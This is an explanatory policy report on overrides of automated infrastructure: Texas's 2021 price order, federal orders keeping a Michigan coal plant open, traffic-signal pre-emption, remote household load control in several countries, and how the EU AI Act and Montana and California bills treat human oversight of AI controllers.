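On 15 February the state's Public Utility Commission observed that prices had fallen as low as about $1,200 per megawatt-hour during the day. It reasoned that if utilities were cutting people off, power was as scarce as it could be, so the price should be at its maximum. It ordered ERCOT to ensure that it was, and issued a second order the next day. The law firm Haynes Boone says the orders set the price at the market cap of $9,000. FOX 4's *Texas Supreme Court sides with state regulators hiking prices during 2021 winter* reports that the aim was to increase generation and reduce demand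 from large industrial users, and that the price stayed at the cap for four days.

The reasoning was sound while the cuts lasted. It is much harder to defend after load shedding ended late on 17 February, because the price stayed at the cap until the morning of the 19th. ERCOT's independent market monitor objected to those extra hours, and its estimate is the source of the best-known cost figure, $16 billion. The Dallas Express spreads that sum over all four days. The sum is also a gross figure, since companies that generated power for their own customers, or had bought it in advance at a fixed price, didn't pay $9,000 for it.

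Estimates also vary for the losses of Luminant, the generating company that sued to overturn the orders. The Dallas Express puts them at nearly $1 billion, while The Texas Tribune (2023) gives at least $1.6 billion for Luminant's parent company, Vistra. The larger figure includes what Vistra paid for expensive natural gas, which the commission's orders didn't control. A generator could lose money when power prices were high because its plants were producing less than it had promised to deliver and it had to buy the difference.

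Luminant won at first, when an appeals court in Austin found in March 2023 that the commission had gone too far by "eliminat[ing] competition entirely" (quoted by the law firm McGuireWoods). According to the Texas Supreme Court's summary, *Pub. Util. Comm’n of Tex v. Luminant Energy Co*, the two questions were whether the commission had the authority to fix the price and whether a court could undo the resulting trades two years later.

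The supreme court ruled 7–0 for the commission on 14 June 2024, according to E&E News' *Court finds Texas was right to max out electricity prices*. Locke Lord's *Texas Supreme Court Issues Electric Opinion on PUC Orders During Winter Storm* (2024) explains that the court found the commission had acted within its authority and had substantially followed the procedure for emergency rules. State law calls for both competitive prices and a reliable grid. In the law firm Reed Smith's summary, the court's view is that competition sometimes has to give way and that the commission should judge when. The state could still recalculate the prices, but nobody can force it to.

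The court deferred to the commission, so its ruling isn't evidence that the order produced more power. Frozen plants couldn't run at any price, and owners of working plants already had a strong reason to run them at $1,200. The order may have persuaded some factories to use less power.

Texas has since turned the improvised override into a standing rule that sets prices at the maximum, now $5,000, in such emergencies. An appeals court struck down the rule, but the state supreme court threw out that decision in a companion case, according to the Texas Civil Justice League, a business group. The supreme court held that the challengers couldn't take the commission's approval of the rule straight to the appeals court, so it never decided whether the rule was lawful. All the commissioners who were in office during the storm left soon afterwards, so there was some accountability, though buyers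 didn't get their money back.

### Federal orders to keep plants open

The J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan can produce 1,420 MW. Its main owner, Consumers Energy, planned to close it on 31 May 2025, fifteen years before the end of its design life, according to the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-39*. State regulators and the regional grid operator, MISO, had approved the closure. Eight days before the planned closing date, US energy secretary Chris Wright ordered the plant to stay available for another 90 days.

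Dispatch software can only choose among existing plants, so an order like this overrides the planners who decided which plants the software could use. The software can still determine how much power the Campbell plant produces.

The secretary's power comes from section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. It applies in wartime, or when the secretary finds an emergency because of a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of power, plants, fuel or water, or "other causes". Previous secretaries mostly used it for short crises such as storms, but Wright has used it much more widely. Utility Dive reported that by March 2026 his orders covered six plants totaling about 4,300 MW, and that the department had renewed every order that expired. Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026) lists five coal plants, in Washington state, Indiana, Michigan and Colorado.

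In its *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026), the department defended its finding that parts of the Midwest faced a shortage of both electricity and power plants. It argued that rising demand threatens blackouts and that an emergency doesn't have to be imminent. The worry about demand is reasonable, but the evidence for an emergency in summer 2025 was weak. MISO had secured a summer reserve margin of just over 10%, against a requirement of 7.9%, according to Latitude Media. Two of Campbell's units broke down a few weeks into the first order.

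Published costs range from $43 million to more than $300 million, mainly because some figures subtract what the plant earned from selling power and others don't. A letter from the Wisconsin governor's office (2026) gives $290 million by February 2026, "more than $600,000 per day". These figures are inconsistent, because $290 million would be about $1.35 million a day if it covered the roughly 215 days from the planned closure to the end of 2025. RTO Insider's *DOE Reups Campbell Coal Plant Emergency Ops; Losses Top $135M* put the losses at over $135 million, which is about $630,000 a day over the same period.

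The right figure is probably around $600,000 a day after sales. That fits the estimate of up to $180 million by March 2026 in Danis (2026), *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act*, and the $300 million the owner had reported spending by November. Canary Media quotes the company's lawyer as giving the $43 million figure for the orders so far, but it is close to the $41 million the company had requested for the first order alone.

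The federal energy regulator spread the costs over MISO's northern and central regions, so households in 11 states are paying for a plant that Michigan had arranged to do without. News From The States' *Nessel vows another challenge as DOE issues 6th order keeping Campbell plant* (2026) reports that the closure was expected to save Michigan customers $600 million by 2040. Danis argues that customers will pay even if the courts strike down the orders.

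Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and several environmental groups sued. On 11 September 2026, three judges of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled unanimously against the department (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle, 2026, *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*). The court read section 202(c) narrowly in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). The department must identify a risk of substantial harm from too little electricity, and that risk must require immediate action by the department in particular. States have the main responsibility for deciding which plants they need, so the federal power is a last resort. The court warned that the department's reading of "emergency" "invites frequent federal interventions" (quoted in Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant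 retirement as overstep*).

Campbell is still open. The judges struck down the first order more than a year after it had run out, and by then the department had issued five more. *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant online* (Walton, 2026) reports that the department issued a seventh on 13 November. If it lasts 90 days like the others, it will expire in February 2027. Environmental groups are considering another challenge. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling* reports that a coalition of states led by West Virginia has asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling weakens the department "at a hard moment for the grid".

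When review takes nearly 16 months, the department can keep a 90-day override in place almost indefinitely by renewing it. A court could fix this by reviewing renewals faster, or Congress could require a state or grid operator to agree before the department renews an order.

### Fire engines and police officers

In the United States, the crew of a fire engine can override a traffic signal from the driver's seat. The approaching vehicle sends a request by infrared light, radio or a GPS-based system. The controller ends the green on the other street, gives the engine's street a green light and holds it until the vehicle has passed. Engineers call this pre-emption. The signal can then take several cycles to resynchronise with neighbouring signals. A late bus usually gets only "priority", a few extra seconds of green within the normal cycle.

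The national rules for US signals allow pre-emption to shorten or skip the walk signal and the countdown after it, but never the yellow light that warns drivers. A slow walker can therefore have less time to cross than the signal indicated. Crews can see people in the road and slow down, and a city could reduce the risk further by having vehicles send their requests earlier.

Local agencies choose which vehicles get a transmitter that overrides traffic signals. Since 2005, it has been a federal crime to use one without authorization or to sell one to an unauthorized person. Early receivers responded to any light that flashed at the right rate. Newer ones can check a code from the vehicle and record which vehicle made the request, when, and for how long it held the signal. A fire chief can compare those records with the emergency calls to find crews who use their transmitters to get back to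 the station sooner.

In many US cities, police officers can unlock a small panel on the side of a traffic signal cabinet, then set the lights to flashing or change them by hand with a button. Drivers must follow an officer's gestures even if the lights contradict them. Staff in a traffic control centre can also select an incident plan, and their system will normally log the command, but an officer at the cabinet may leave no record of the reason. Cities rarely publish anything like California's monthly reports on either kind of override, so it is hard to tell whether officers do better than the signals they replace.

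### Do human overrides improve decisions?

Many governments require a person to oversee their software, on the assumption that the person will catch its mistakes. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 40 such policies and found two problems. First, the evidence suggests that people can't provide the oversight these policies require, because they tend to defer to software when it is wrong and overrule it when it is right. Second, the policies make poor software look acceptable, because an agency can point to the human overseer instead of showing that the software works.

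Green would require an agency to justify using the software at all, and to show evidence that its form of oversight works, before the public reviewed the plan. He has since pointed out that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to get through (Hindi, 2025).

Newer research mostly supports his doubts about people's performance. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation. When they did, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most judges' overrides were no better than chance. The other 10% beat the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of information it didn't have. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than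 the better of the two alone, although the combination helped when people alone outperformed the AI.

Grid operators could reply that they are nothing like these overseers. They must be certified, train for emergencies, and watch one system all day. They usually find out within minutes whether an action worked, whereas a judge never learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. They also have clear authority to act, and they know that they are being recorded and that somebody may listen to the recording.

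The reply is convincing for some overrides. An operator who blocks an instruction because a sensor has failed knows something the software doesn't, the same advantage the best judges had. CAISO's monitor reports that many of the five-minute results operators blocked would otherwise have needed a price correction. This is fairly good evidence that those blocks were right, though it isn't a controlled comparison.

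This argument is weaker for the 1,400 MW that operators add on an average evening. Operators in neighbouring areas have similar training and add much less, though California's greater dependence on solar power may explain part of the difference. An adjustment that large and regular also isn't really a correction, because forecasters could fix a forecast that was reliably too low at 6 p.m. The operators probably want more spare capacity than the software's objective calls for, and every evening they favour reliability over cost more than the software does. They may well be right, but the organization's board should make that decision, after a public debate about what the extra capacity is worth.

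CAISO could test this easily. It has the software, the original forecasts and a record of every adjustment, so it could rerun past evenings without the adjustments and count how often the grid would have run short of power. The monitor could publish the result next to the price effect. But nobody can rerun the Texas winter storm with a lower price, and the Department of Energy hasn't let any of its orders lapse, so there has been no chance to see whether the grid could manage without the plant.

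Operators and officials also share a reason to be too cautious. They will be asked why they didn't act if the lights go out, but very few customers will notice the cost of an unnecessary intervention because it is spread across millions of bills.

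## Can households refuse remote control of their equipment?

A grid operator that expects a shortage can try to reduce demand as well as add supply. Utilities can now remotely raise the setting on a customer's thermostat, slow a car charger or heat pump, or stop solar panels from exporting. This lets them avoid building power plants and cables for a few extreme hours a year, and the household usually gets a payment or a quicker connection in return. A household's right to refuse a particular command depends on where it is and what contract it signed.

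### What happens during a thermostat event

SMUD, Sacramento's community-owned utility, has a voluntary thermostat programme with more than 30,000 participants. *Smart Thermostat DR Gets a Makeover* (Liddell, Austin and Chakraborty) describes how it works. Up to 15 times each summer, SMUD calls an "event" of up to four hours, and the thermostat makers' software raises the temperature setting in each home so that the air conditioner runs less. Households get up to $50 for joining and $25 a year, and they can turn the setting back at any time.

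An average home saves 0.74 kW during an event, about a quarter of what it would otherwise have used. The saving fades as homes warm up to the new setting and their air conditioners restart, and as some people override the event because they are too hot. In four-hour events in 2024, the saving averaged 1.32 kW in the best hour and 0.34 kW in the worst.

Most participants seem content. Only 6% of those who answered SMUD's survey said they were unlikely to stay. Parks Associates' *One in five homes with a smart thermostat* estimates that about four million US households have joined such programmes, and reports that 35% of consumers barely noticed an event. (Parks wrote its paper with a company that sells these services.)

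### How many people override

In *Beyond Automation*, Bourg, Godinez and colleagues cite an opt-out rate of 14.8% in California in 2019, which reduced the total saving by the same percentage. *Quantifying the Impact of Participant Override Behavior* found a rate of about 15% in one Californian programme that year, so the two figures may partly describe the same households.

The second study measured reliability and found a larger loss. Planners use a figure called effective load carrying capability, roughly the share of a resource's capacity that they can count on when the grid is short of power. Overrides reduced it from 34% to 25%, a loss of about a quarter. One likely reason is that after an override, the air conditioner has to work harder than normal for a while to cool a house that has warmed up, and people in the field trial by Bourg and colleagues tended to choose a setting about a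 degree beyond their original one.

Published override rates may also be too low, because utilities remove customers who frequently opt out. The thermostat maker ecobee reported average participation of 73% across 11 emergency events, according to Business Wire. The other 27% may include offline thermostats as well as people who refused.

*Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data* studied about 5,000 US households and found that temperature, housing type and past overrides all influenced refusals. How often the utility changes the setting matters too. When Bourg and colleagues changed it every hour, which meant up to seven notifications per event, no thermostat completed all of a day's commands. Their trial covered only 63 homes, but the result is a good reason to avoid frequent changes and notifications.

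### Xcel's locked thermostats

One of the two thermostat brands in that trial lets the operator block overrides, but the researchers chose not to use this feature. Xcel Energy locked thermostats in Colorado on 30 August 2022, leaving about 22,000 members of its AC Rewards programme unable to change their settings for hours, according to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*. One customer's thermostat was stuck at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C). Others reported on social media indoor temperatures as high as 88°F (31°C).

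Members of Xcel's thermostat program got $100 for joining and $25 a year. They could normally override an event, but not during an "energy emergency", according to the Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers’ thermostats over ‘energy emergency’* (2022). Newser's *On a Hot Day, Utility Takes Control of Thermostats* reported that Xcel blamed the emergency on a power outage in Pueblo, hot weather and heavy use of air conditioners.

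Xcel replied, correctly, that the programme was voluntary. But Boston 25 News reported that this was the first time in the programme's six years that Xcel had locked members out, so they had learned from experience that they could always override its control. Their consent to a clause that Xcel had never used before is weak evidence that they understood it.

The lock also probably added very little power. If these homes saved as much as Sacramento's, they would have provided about 16 MW with overrides allowed. Blocking a 15% opt-out rate would have added about 3 MW, which is what 1,000 Sacramento homes use on a hot afternoon. Xcel could have gotten the same 3 MW by enrolling about 4,000 more members, for roughly $400,000 in sign-up credits and $100,000 a year, plus whatever the thermostat makers charge for access. The lock would have added more if many people had wanted to override that day.

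In August 2025, Colorado again had high temperatures and a power plant outage, and Xcel issued an emergency alert, according to the Colorado General Assembly. Xcel Energy (2025) asked customers to voluntarily set their thermostats to 78°F or higher from 3 p.m. to 10 p.m. If 1% of its 1.3 million Colorado customers had each cut 1 kW, demand would have fallen by 13 MW. It isn't clear whether Xcel has changed the emergency clause since 2022.

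### Germany's guaranteed minimum

If everyone on a German street charges a car at once, the local cable can overload even when the country has plenty of power. The German Energy Agency, dena (2024), explains that connecting heat pumps and chargers can't wait until operators have strengthened the network. Operators therefore must connect them without delay, and in return may limit their power when the local network is under strain.

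The rules have been binding since 1 January 2024, according to the municipal utility Stadtwerke Bamberg (2025). Under Stadtwerke Bad Nauheim's *TMA Netzorientierte Steuerung*, anyone who installs a new heat pump or charger must tell the network operator beforehand and fit control equipment once it is available, so a household consents only by choosing to install the device.

A household can't refuse a limit. The operator sends its command to the device through the metering company, and the device's owner must make sure the device carries it out immediately, according to envelio, which sells grid software. But Ohra Energie, a regional supplier, tells its customers that the law bars the operator from switching the device off completely. The operator must usually leave a directly controlled device at least 4.2 kW, according to envelio. Over eight hours, that puts about 34 kWh into a car, enough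 for roughly 185 km at 18 kWh per 100 km.

In return, the household pays lower network charges. It can take a flat annual reduction or, with a separate meter, a lower price per kilowatt-hour. Households with a smart meter can combine the flat reduction with charges that vary by time of day. Fraunhofer CINES (2025), a research group, argues that such variable charges could make forced limits rarer, especially if operators could adjust the charges at short notice.

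A minimum amount of power doesn't limit how long a restriction lasts. A study for the consumer federation vzbv (2022) welcomed the main features of the regulator's 2022 draft but criticized the lack of a cap on the hours of restriction per day. A cap matters more for a poorly insulated house in a cold week than for a car, which can charge slowly all night.

There is still little evidence from practice. In its *FAQ § 14a EnWG* (2024), Stadtwerke Bamberg expected the necessary control boxes to become available only in 2026. Many early customers therefore probably got the lower charges before anyone could limit their devices.

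### Switching off solar in Australia

On mild, sunny days, Australia can have too much power. More than a third of its homes have rooftop solar, and at times they need so little from the grid that too few of the large plants that keep it secure can run. As a last resort, AEMO, the market operator, can order local networks to turn rooftop solar down or off.

AEMO's *Managing Minimum System Load (MSL)* lists three episodes, all in South Australia:

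- On 14 March 2021, the network used its new powers for the first time and cut a small amount of solar for a short time.
- In November 2022, a storm brought down a transmission tower and separated most of the state from the rest of the grid. The network cut solar on six days, for four to nine hours a day and by up to about 410 MW.
- On 15 February 2024, after damage to transmission lines, it cut 51 MW. Only 5 MW came from systems smaller than 200 kW, the category that includes households.

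In two of the three cases, damaged lines had cut the state off or threatened to, so it could not rely on exporting its surplus.

More Australian states are adopting schemes to cut solar output remotely, although the rules differ by state. South Australia, Queensland, Victoria and Western Australia already have them. New South Wales is adding one that its networks may use only when AEMO instructs them to, according to the NSW Government's *Emergency Backstop Mechanism*. Endeavour Energy, one of those networks, gives owners until 31 December 2026 to finish installing systems it has already approved, according to its *NSW Emergency backstop mechanism*. Owners who miss that deadline must apply again.

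AEMO normally warns the market about a day before a possible event, and its notices have three levels of urgency. AEMO's *Minimum system load* explains that only solar systems installed or upgraded after their state's scheme began can be turned down. Households with older panels therefore keep exporting while their neighbours' newer systems are turned down.

In most states except Queensland, households that accept remote switch-off are supposed to get "flexible exports" in return. These use the same technology to let a home send out more than the usual fixed limit of about 5 kW when the local network has room. RenewEconomy reports that South Australia has fully introduced flexible exports but that other states have been slow. Many owners in those states may therefore accept the switch-off before they get the benefit.

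### Britain's licence for companies that control appliances

Britain is writing its rules while the market is still small. Companies that contract with households to control their appliances, and companies that send the control signals, will need a licence. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero plans to open applications in March 2027 and make the licence compulsory a year later, if Parliament agrees (*Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme*, 2026). Ofgem, the energy regulator, included only a draft application form in its August 2026 decision, *Smart Secure Electricity Systems* (2026), because the legislation had not yet passed.

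Ofgem's *Load control consumer protection guidance* (2026) says companies "must" get explicit permission to control an appliance but only that they "should" let customers override that control. The government thinks manufacturers are better placed to guarantee an override, and separate rules will require them to build one into the appliance. Under proposals in a UK Government impact assessment, British appliances would also have to wait a random number of minutes before responding, so that they don't all switch at once, and users could override this delay.

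Even if an appliance has an override button, the customer may have to pay for using it. Ofgem's sample questions for companies include whether overriding will lead to "financial penalties or higher operating costs", so it evidently expects some contracts to charge for it. One respondent to the consultation wanted override rights to be among the main terms that companies must explain before a customer signs. The government refused, partly because this might make companies responsible for a function that belongs to the manufacturer. Companies must still disclose their charges, which should include any penalty for overriding, but adding a sentence on when and how a customer can override would take them very little effort.

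Customers will also be able to leave, and an exit fee can't exceed the company's direct loss. That protects people from a bad contract, but it doesn't help someone whose heating has been turned down on a cold evening. The licence may be a weak check at first, because a company gets one automatically if Ofgem doesn't decide on its application within the transition period.

### When many people refuse at once

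| | California thermostats | Xcel in Colorado, 2022 | Germany | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Household joins | Household joins | Compulsory for new devices | Condition of new or upgraded solar |
| Notice | Message in the app or on the thermostat | Message on the locked thermostat | Command goes to the device | Warning to the market, usually a day ahead |
| Right to refuse | Yes | Not in an emergency | No | No |
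| Guaranteed minimum | None, but the household can override | None in the reported terms | Usually 4.2 kW | Grid supply continues, but no minimum for solar |
| Payment | Up to $50, then $25 a year in Sacramento | $100, then $25 a year | Lower network charges | Larger exports at other times, in some states |

A right to refuse protects the household that uses it but may harm others. If overrides leave a utility 3 MW short and it has no other reserve, it may have to shed load, and 1,000 homes could lose all their power because a few thousand chose to stay a few degrees cooler.

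A utility can avoid this by planning for refusals. It knows roughly how many people will override, so it can recruit more households than it needs and count only on the saving that remains. This works well for a region-wide shortage, where a home in one suburb can make up for a home in another. It works less well if the utility plans for the average override rate and many more people override on an unusually hot day.

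When the overload is on a single street, the utility can't make up for refusals by recruiting customers elsewhere. Suppose a transformer has 100 kW to spare for 20 car chargers that each draw 11 kW. Limiting every charger to 4.2 kW brings the total down from 220 kW to 84 kW. If three of the 20 owners refuse, the total is about 104 kW and the transformer overloads. Germany's combination of a compulsory limit and a guaranteed minimum suits this case, because nobody can refuse and leave the neighbours to cut back more, and everyone can still charge. The minimum can also force the operator to strengthen the network. With 30 chargers, even 4.2 kW each would come to 126 kW, which is more than the transformer can spare.

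Sacramento's utility, SMUD, tested charging customers for refusing. About 600 customers gave up the annual bonus in exchange for slightly cheaper power during the rest of the summer, and paid an extra 50 cents per kilowatt-hour during events. Their power savings were about a third larger than other participants', and about twice as large in the fourth hour. Refusing a 1 kW reduction for four hours would have cost them $2. But SMUD had mostly recruited households that already used little power on summer afternoons, so Liddell and colleagues recommend a randomized trial to test whether the price caused the larger savings. The arrangement also cost SMUD more per customer. As with the outage survey in Texas, what people will pay partly reflects their income.

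SMUD also tried staggering when homes joined each event, so that new homes joined as others warmed up. In four-hour events in 2024, this raised the saving in the worst hour from 0.34 to 0.48 kW per home but reduced the average from 0.70 to 0.54 kW. SMUD wanted a steady saving because the rules for crediting reserves count only the worst of the four hours. That credit is a proxy metric, and pursuing it reduced the energy saved by nearly a quarter. Liddell and colleagues point out that the need for a flat saving comes from these rules and planning software, not from the grid.

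Compulsory control is easiest to defend for Australia's solar panels, because the owner loses some money but the house still has power. It is hardest to defend for heating and cooling, because a locked setting can make someone ill and a utility can usually pay willing customers for the same reduction in electricity use.

### Renters and people with medical needs

Renters often don't choose the equipment. A landlord may install the heat pump or thermostat, and in Germany the reduction in network charges goes to whoever operates the device. If the landlord operates shared heating for a block, tenants may have a colder evening without receiving all of the saving. A fairer programme would pay the tenant directly and let the tenant decide whether to override the remote control.

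Payments based on energy use also favour large homes. In an Ofgem illustration, a household that accepts a new heating schedule most of the time saves 6% on its bill. That is £18 a month in a large house and £3 in a small flat, although both households put up with the same disruption. Sacramento's fixed payment avoids this, but only households with central air conditioning and a compatible thermostat can get it.

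People with medical needs require more than a general right to override, because someone who is ill, asleep or confused by an app may not use it in time. Citizens Advice, a British charity, has asked the government to watch how the new rules affect people who need predictable warmth or struggle with digital controls. Ofgem's guidance requires companies to flag risks and check that a service is suitable before a customer signs up, especially for heating. It also requires them to help customers change their preferences promptly if their health changes.

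An emergency lock should at least exempt people with medical needs. Based on the Sacramento figures, exempting 1,000 of Xcel's 22,000 homes would have made the cut in demand less than 1 MW smaller. Germany's minimum protects people differently, because the limit applies only to devices such as heat pumps and chargers and does not affect a breathing machine plugged into an ordinary socket.

None of these rights helps when the whole circuit loses power. Xcel offers Colorado customers in its medical programme up to $10,000 towards a home battery for use during planned safety shut-offs, according to CU Denver's *When the Power Goes Out, Time Runs Out*. The first phase covered only batteries wired into the whole home, which few renters can install. Xcel planned to add portable batteries by August 2026.

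## What does the law require of those who run these systems?

Unlike households that let a utility control their thermostats, pedestrians have no contract with the city that runs the traffic lights. Families also have no say in which circuits their utility protects from power cuts, so both groups depend on public law. Lawmakers have recently begun to write rules for AI in infrastructure, mostly to prevent accidents and loss of control. These rules barely address whose burdens a controller is designed to consider.

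### When the EU treats a controller as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies many of its strictest requirements to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act covers only software that infers from its inputs how to produce its outputs, so a controller that only follows rules written by people may fall outside it.

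The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set two conditions for this category. First, the system must directly protect people or property from physical harm, for example by detecting a dangerous fault or safely stopping equipment. Software that only improves efficiency or cuts costs doesn't qualify. Second, the operator must be a "critical entity", meaning its national government has formally identified it as providing an essential service. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, calls this "a narrow gateway".

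| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Analyses traffic flow without directly changing the lights |
| Electricity | Detects anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Forecasts demand |
| Water | Senses pressure in the supply network | No example given |
| Gas | No example given | Predicts when a pipeline needs maintenance |
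| Heating | No example given | Patrols a plant by robot to detect faults |

Operators will find some of these distinctions hard to apply. On its *Critical Infrastructure* page, the European Commission classifies as high-risk one system that detects anomalies in grid data to support operators' decisions, but not another that detects them so that an operator can check them. It also excludes from the high-risk category a system that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes, while accepting that a malfunction could affect the grid's stability.

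The Commission says a supplier can't avoid the high-risk label just by adding a human reviewer, yet several of the systems it lists as excluded advise a person instead of acting directly. On the Commission's reading, cost-minimizing dispatch software would probably be exempt if other systems kept the grid safe, but software that chose which circuits to cut off in a shortage would probably be high-risk, because it would be preventing a wider collapse.

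Under the second condition, the same signal software could be high-risk in one city and not in the next. Residents may struggle to find out whether their city's software is high-risk, because an operator doesn't have to tell even its supplier that it is a critical entity. A court might reject this condition, since the Act borrows a definition of critical infrastructure that depends on the equipment and the service, regardless of who runs them. The guidelines don't bind courts. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) expects their final version by the end of 2026.

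### What human oversight means in the Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot faults and stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to stop the system in a safe state. Under Article 26, the operator must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

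The Act doesn't require a person to approve each decision. An adaptive signal system could keep changing the lights by itself, as long as staff could stop it and switch to a safe alternative, such as a fixed timetable. That arrangement is realistic for a controller that acts every few seconds. But people often oversee software badly, and staff whose control-room screen shows only vehicle delay have no reason to step in for pedestrians.

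### The assessment that infrastructure operators can skip

Before using most kinds of high-risk AI, public bodies and private providers of public services must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. The assessment must identify the groups the system is likely to affect, the harm it could do them, and how they can complain. The European Commission's official text of *Article 27* exempts the infrastructure category. A city that had to do this assessment for its traffic lights would have to consider pedestrians before switching the system on.

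The Act leaves infrastructure out of two other protections. Article 86 lets people ask for an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them, but it doesn't cover infrastructure systems. Under Article 49, suppliers register most high-risk systems in an EU database, much of which the public can search. They register infrastructure systems only at national level, so residents can't look them up in the EU database.

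These exemptions probably exist for two reasons. The first is that the Act's preamble describes the risk from infrastructure as accidents that could endanger many lives at once, and a right to an explanation makes more sense for someone refused a loan than for someone waiting at a red light. The second is security. The Commission points out that suppliers to critical infrastructure often already work under confidentiality terms, and a public description of a grid's controls could help an attacker.

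Neither reason justifies skipping the assessment. A city could assess the effects on residents and keep the sensitive parts confidential. And infrastructure decisions can seriously affect individuals, as when a utility cuts power to someone who depends on a breathing machine.

A public body can still choose to do the assessment. The legal scholar Gill-Pedro argues that a decision to assess more than Article 27 requires, or not to use AI at all, falls outside the scope of EU law. Suppliers therefore couldn't use EU internal-market rules to challenge it.

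None of these high-risk duties applies yet. A 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them for the infrastructure category from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The amended *Article 27* keeps the exemption.

### A signal that is safe but unfair

Suppose an AI controller never gives conflicting streams of traffic a green light at once, but makes the average pedestrian wait 80 seconds and the average driver 20.

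The Commission's draft would treat the controller as high-risk if a critical entity runs it, because it changes the lights. One of the draft's examples is an "Intelligent Traffic Control System" that can give some road users priority over others, which the Commission presents as a key advantage because it smooths traffic. The Commission calls the system high-risk because a malfunction could cause crashes or gridlock or delay ambulances, and it doesn't mention long waits for pedestrians.

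Article 9 would still require the supplier to consider foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. But discrimination law doesn't protect pedestrians as a group, so a long wait would rarely violate anyone's rights. Older or disabled people would have a stronger case if the system put them at a particular disadvantage.

The most promising argument is that this controller isn't really safe. According to the US guidance cited earlier, pedestrians become very likely to cross on red once the average wait passes 60 seconds. A supplier can foresee that, so it should treat an 80-second wait as a risk to life. Regulators can't test the argument until the duties apply.

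If the same software only recommended timings to an engineer, it would probably fall outside the category, even though pedestrians would wait just as long. Those who run an unfair but safe controller can therefore avoid these duties entirely, and even if the Act covers the controller, they owe very little to the people it delays. Older laws can reach further. Courts ordered accessible signals in New York and Chicago under disability law, without needing to ask whether the signals used AI.

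### How Montana dropped its shutdown rule

As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". It would also have required them to test a plan for running the facility without AI and to review that plan every year.

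Legislators then removed the shutdown requirement, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, and also dropped the fallback plan. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) instead requires a "reasonable" risk management policy that takes account of a recognized standard. One of the standards it names, "ISO/IEC 4200", seems to be a misprint for 42001. Under the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), the operator writes this policy after deploying the system, or can use a plan prepared under federal requirements instead.

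This is binding law, but the Act names no regulator to read the policies and sets no penalty for failing to write one, so it's unclear who would enforce it. The Act also applies only to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", which it doesn't define. Other AI laws use the phrase for decisions about one person's job, loan or housing. If the Act uses it the same way, software running a substation might not be covered.

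The Act doesn't cover traffic signals either. Its list of facilities, in the Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025), comes from a trespass law, which has little reason to mention them. The list includes power lines, water treatment plants, dams and prisons.

The Act may also make a shutdown rule harder to pass later. It allows government to restrict private computing only when necessary for a compelling public interest. The original bill listed the ability to shut down AI in critical infrastructure as an example of such an interest, but the final version mentions only a risk management policy. The examples aren't exhaustive, so a city could still argue for a shutdown rule, but it can no longer cite shutdown as a listed example. The Act doesn't appear to stop a city from requiring an off switch in systems it buys for itself.

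Suddenly shutting down a controller can itself cause a blackout or a crash, which is a reasonable argument against a crude off switch. The original bill directed operators to consider such disruptions, and the tested fallback plan would have reduced the danger.

### California's bill on human approval

California's Senate Bill 833 began as a statement of intent to ban AI from making or carrying out plans on critical infrastructure. By July 2025, according to CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025), the bill would have required a person to monitor the AI in real time and approve each action beforehand. If approval would be "substantially disruptive", the agency could review the system's actions periodically instead.

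Fast controllers would usually have fallen under the exception. A network of 100 adaptive signals, each changing three times in a 90-second cycle, makes more than three changes a second, too many for anyone to approve individually. Periodic review would have been more useful than routine approval of each change. But under the bill, reviewers would have had to check only "accuracy and reliability", and a controller can be accurate and reliable even if its objective leaves out pedestrians.

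California's SB 833 covered only state agencies, so it would not have applied to city traffic signals or private utilities. Agencies would have sent the state's technology department a summary of a yearly assessment. The public couldn't have requested those summaries, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025).

An earlier version of the bill also required anyone whose AI caused serious harm or disruption to infrastructure to report it, within four hours if there was an urgent threat. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, agreed to drop this requirement because of concerns that included conflicts with other bills. An industry coalition led by the trade group TechNet had opposed the bill, and the committee's staff thought this change addressed the coalition's main objection. Dropping the requirement was a significant loss because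 incident reports could have shown which controllers were failing and whether human oversight had helped.

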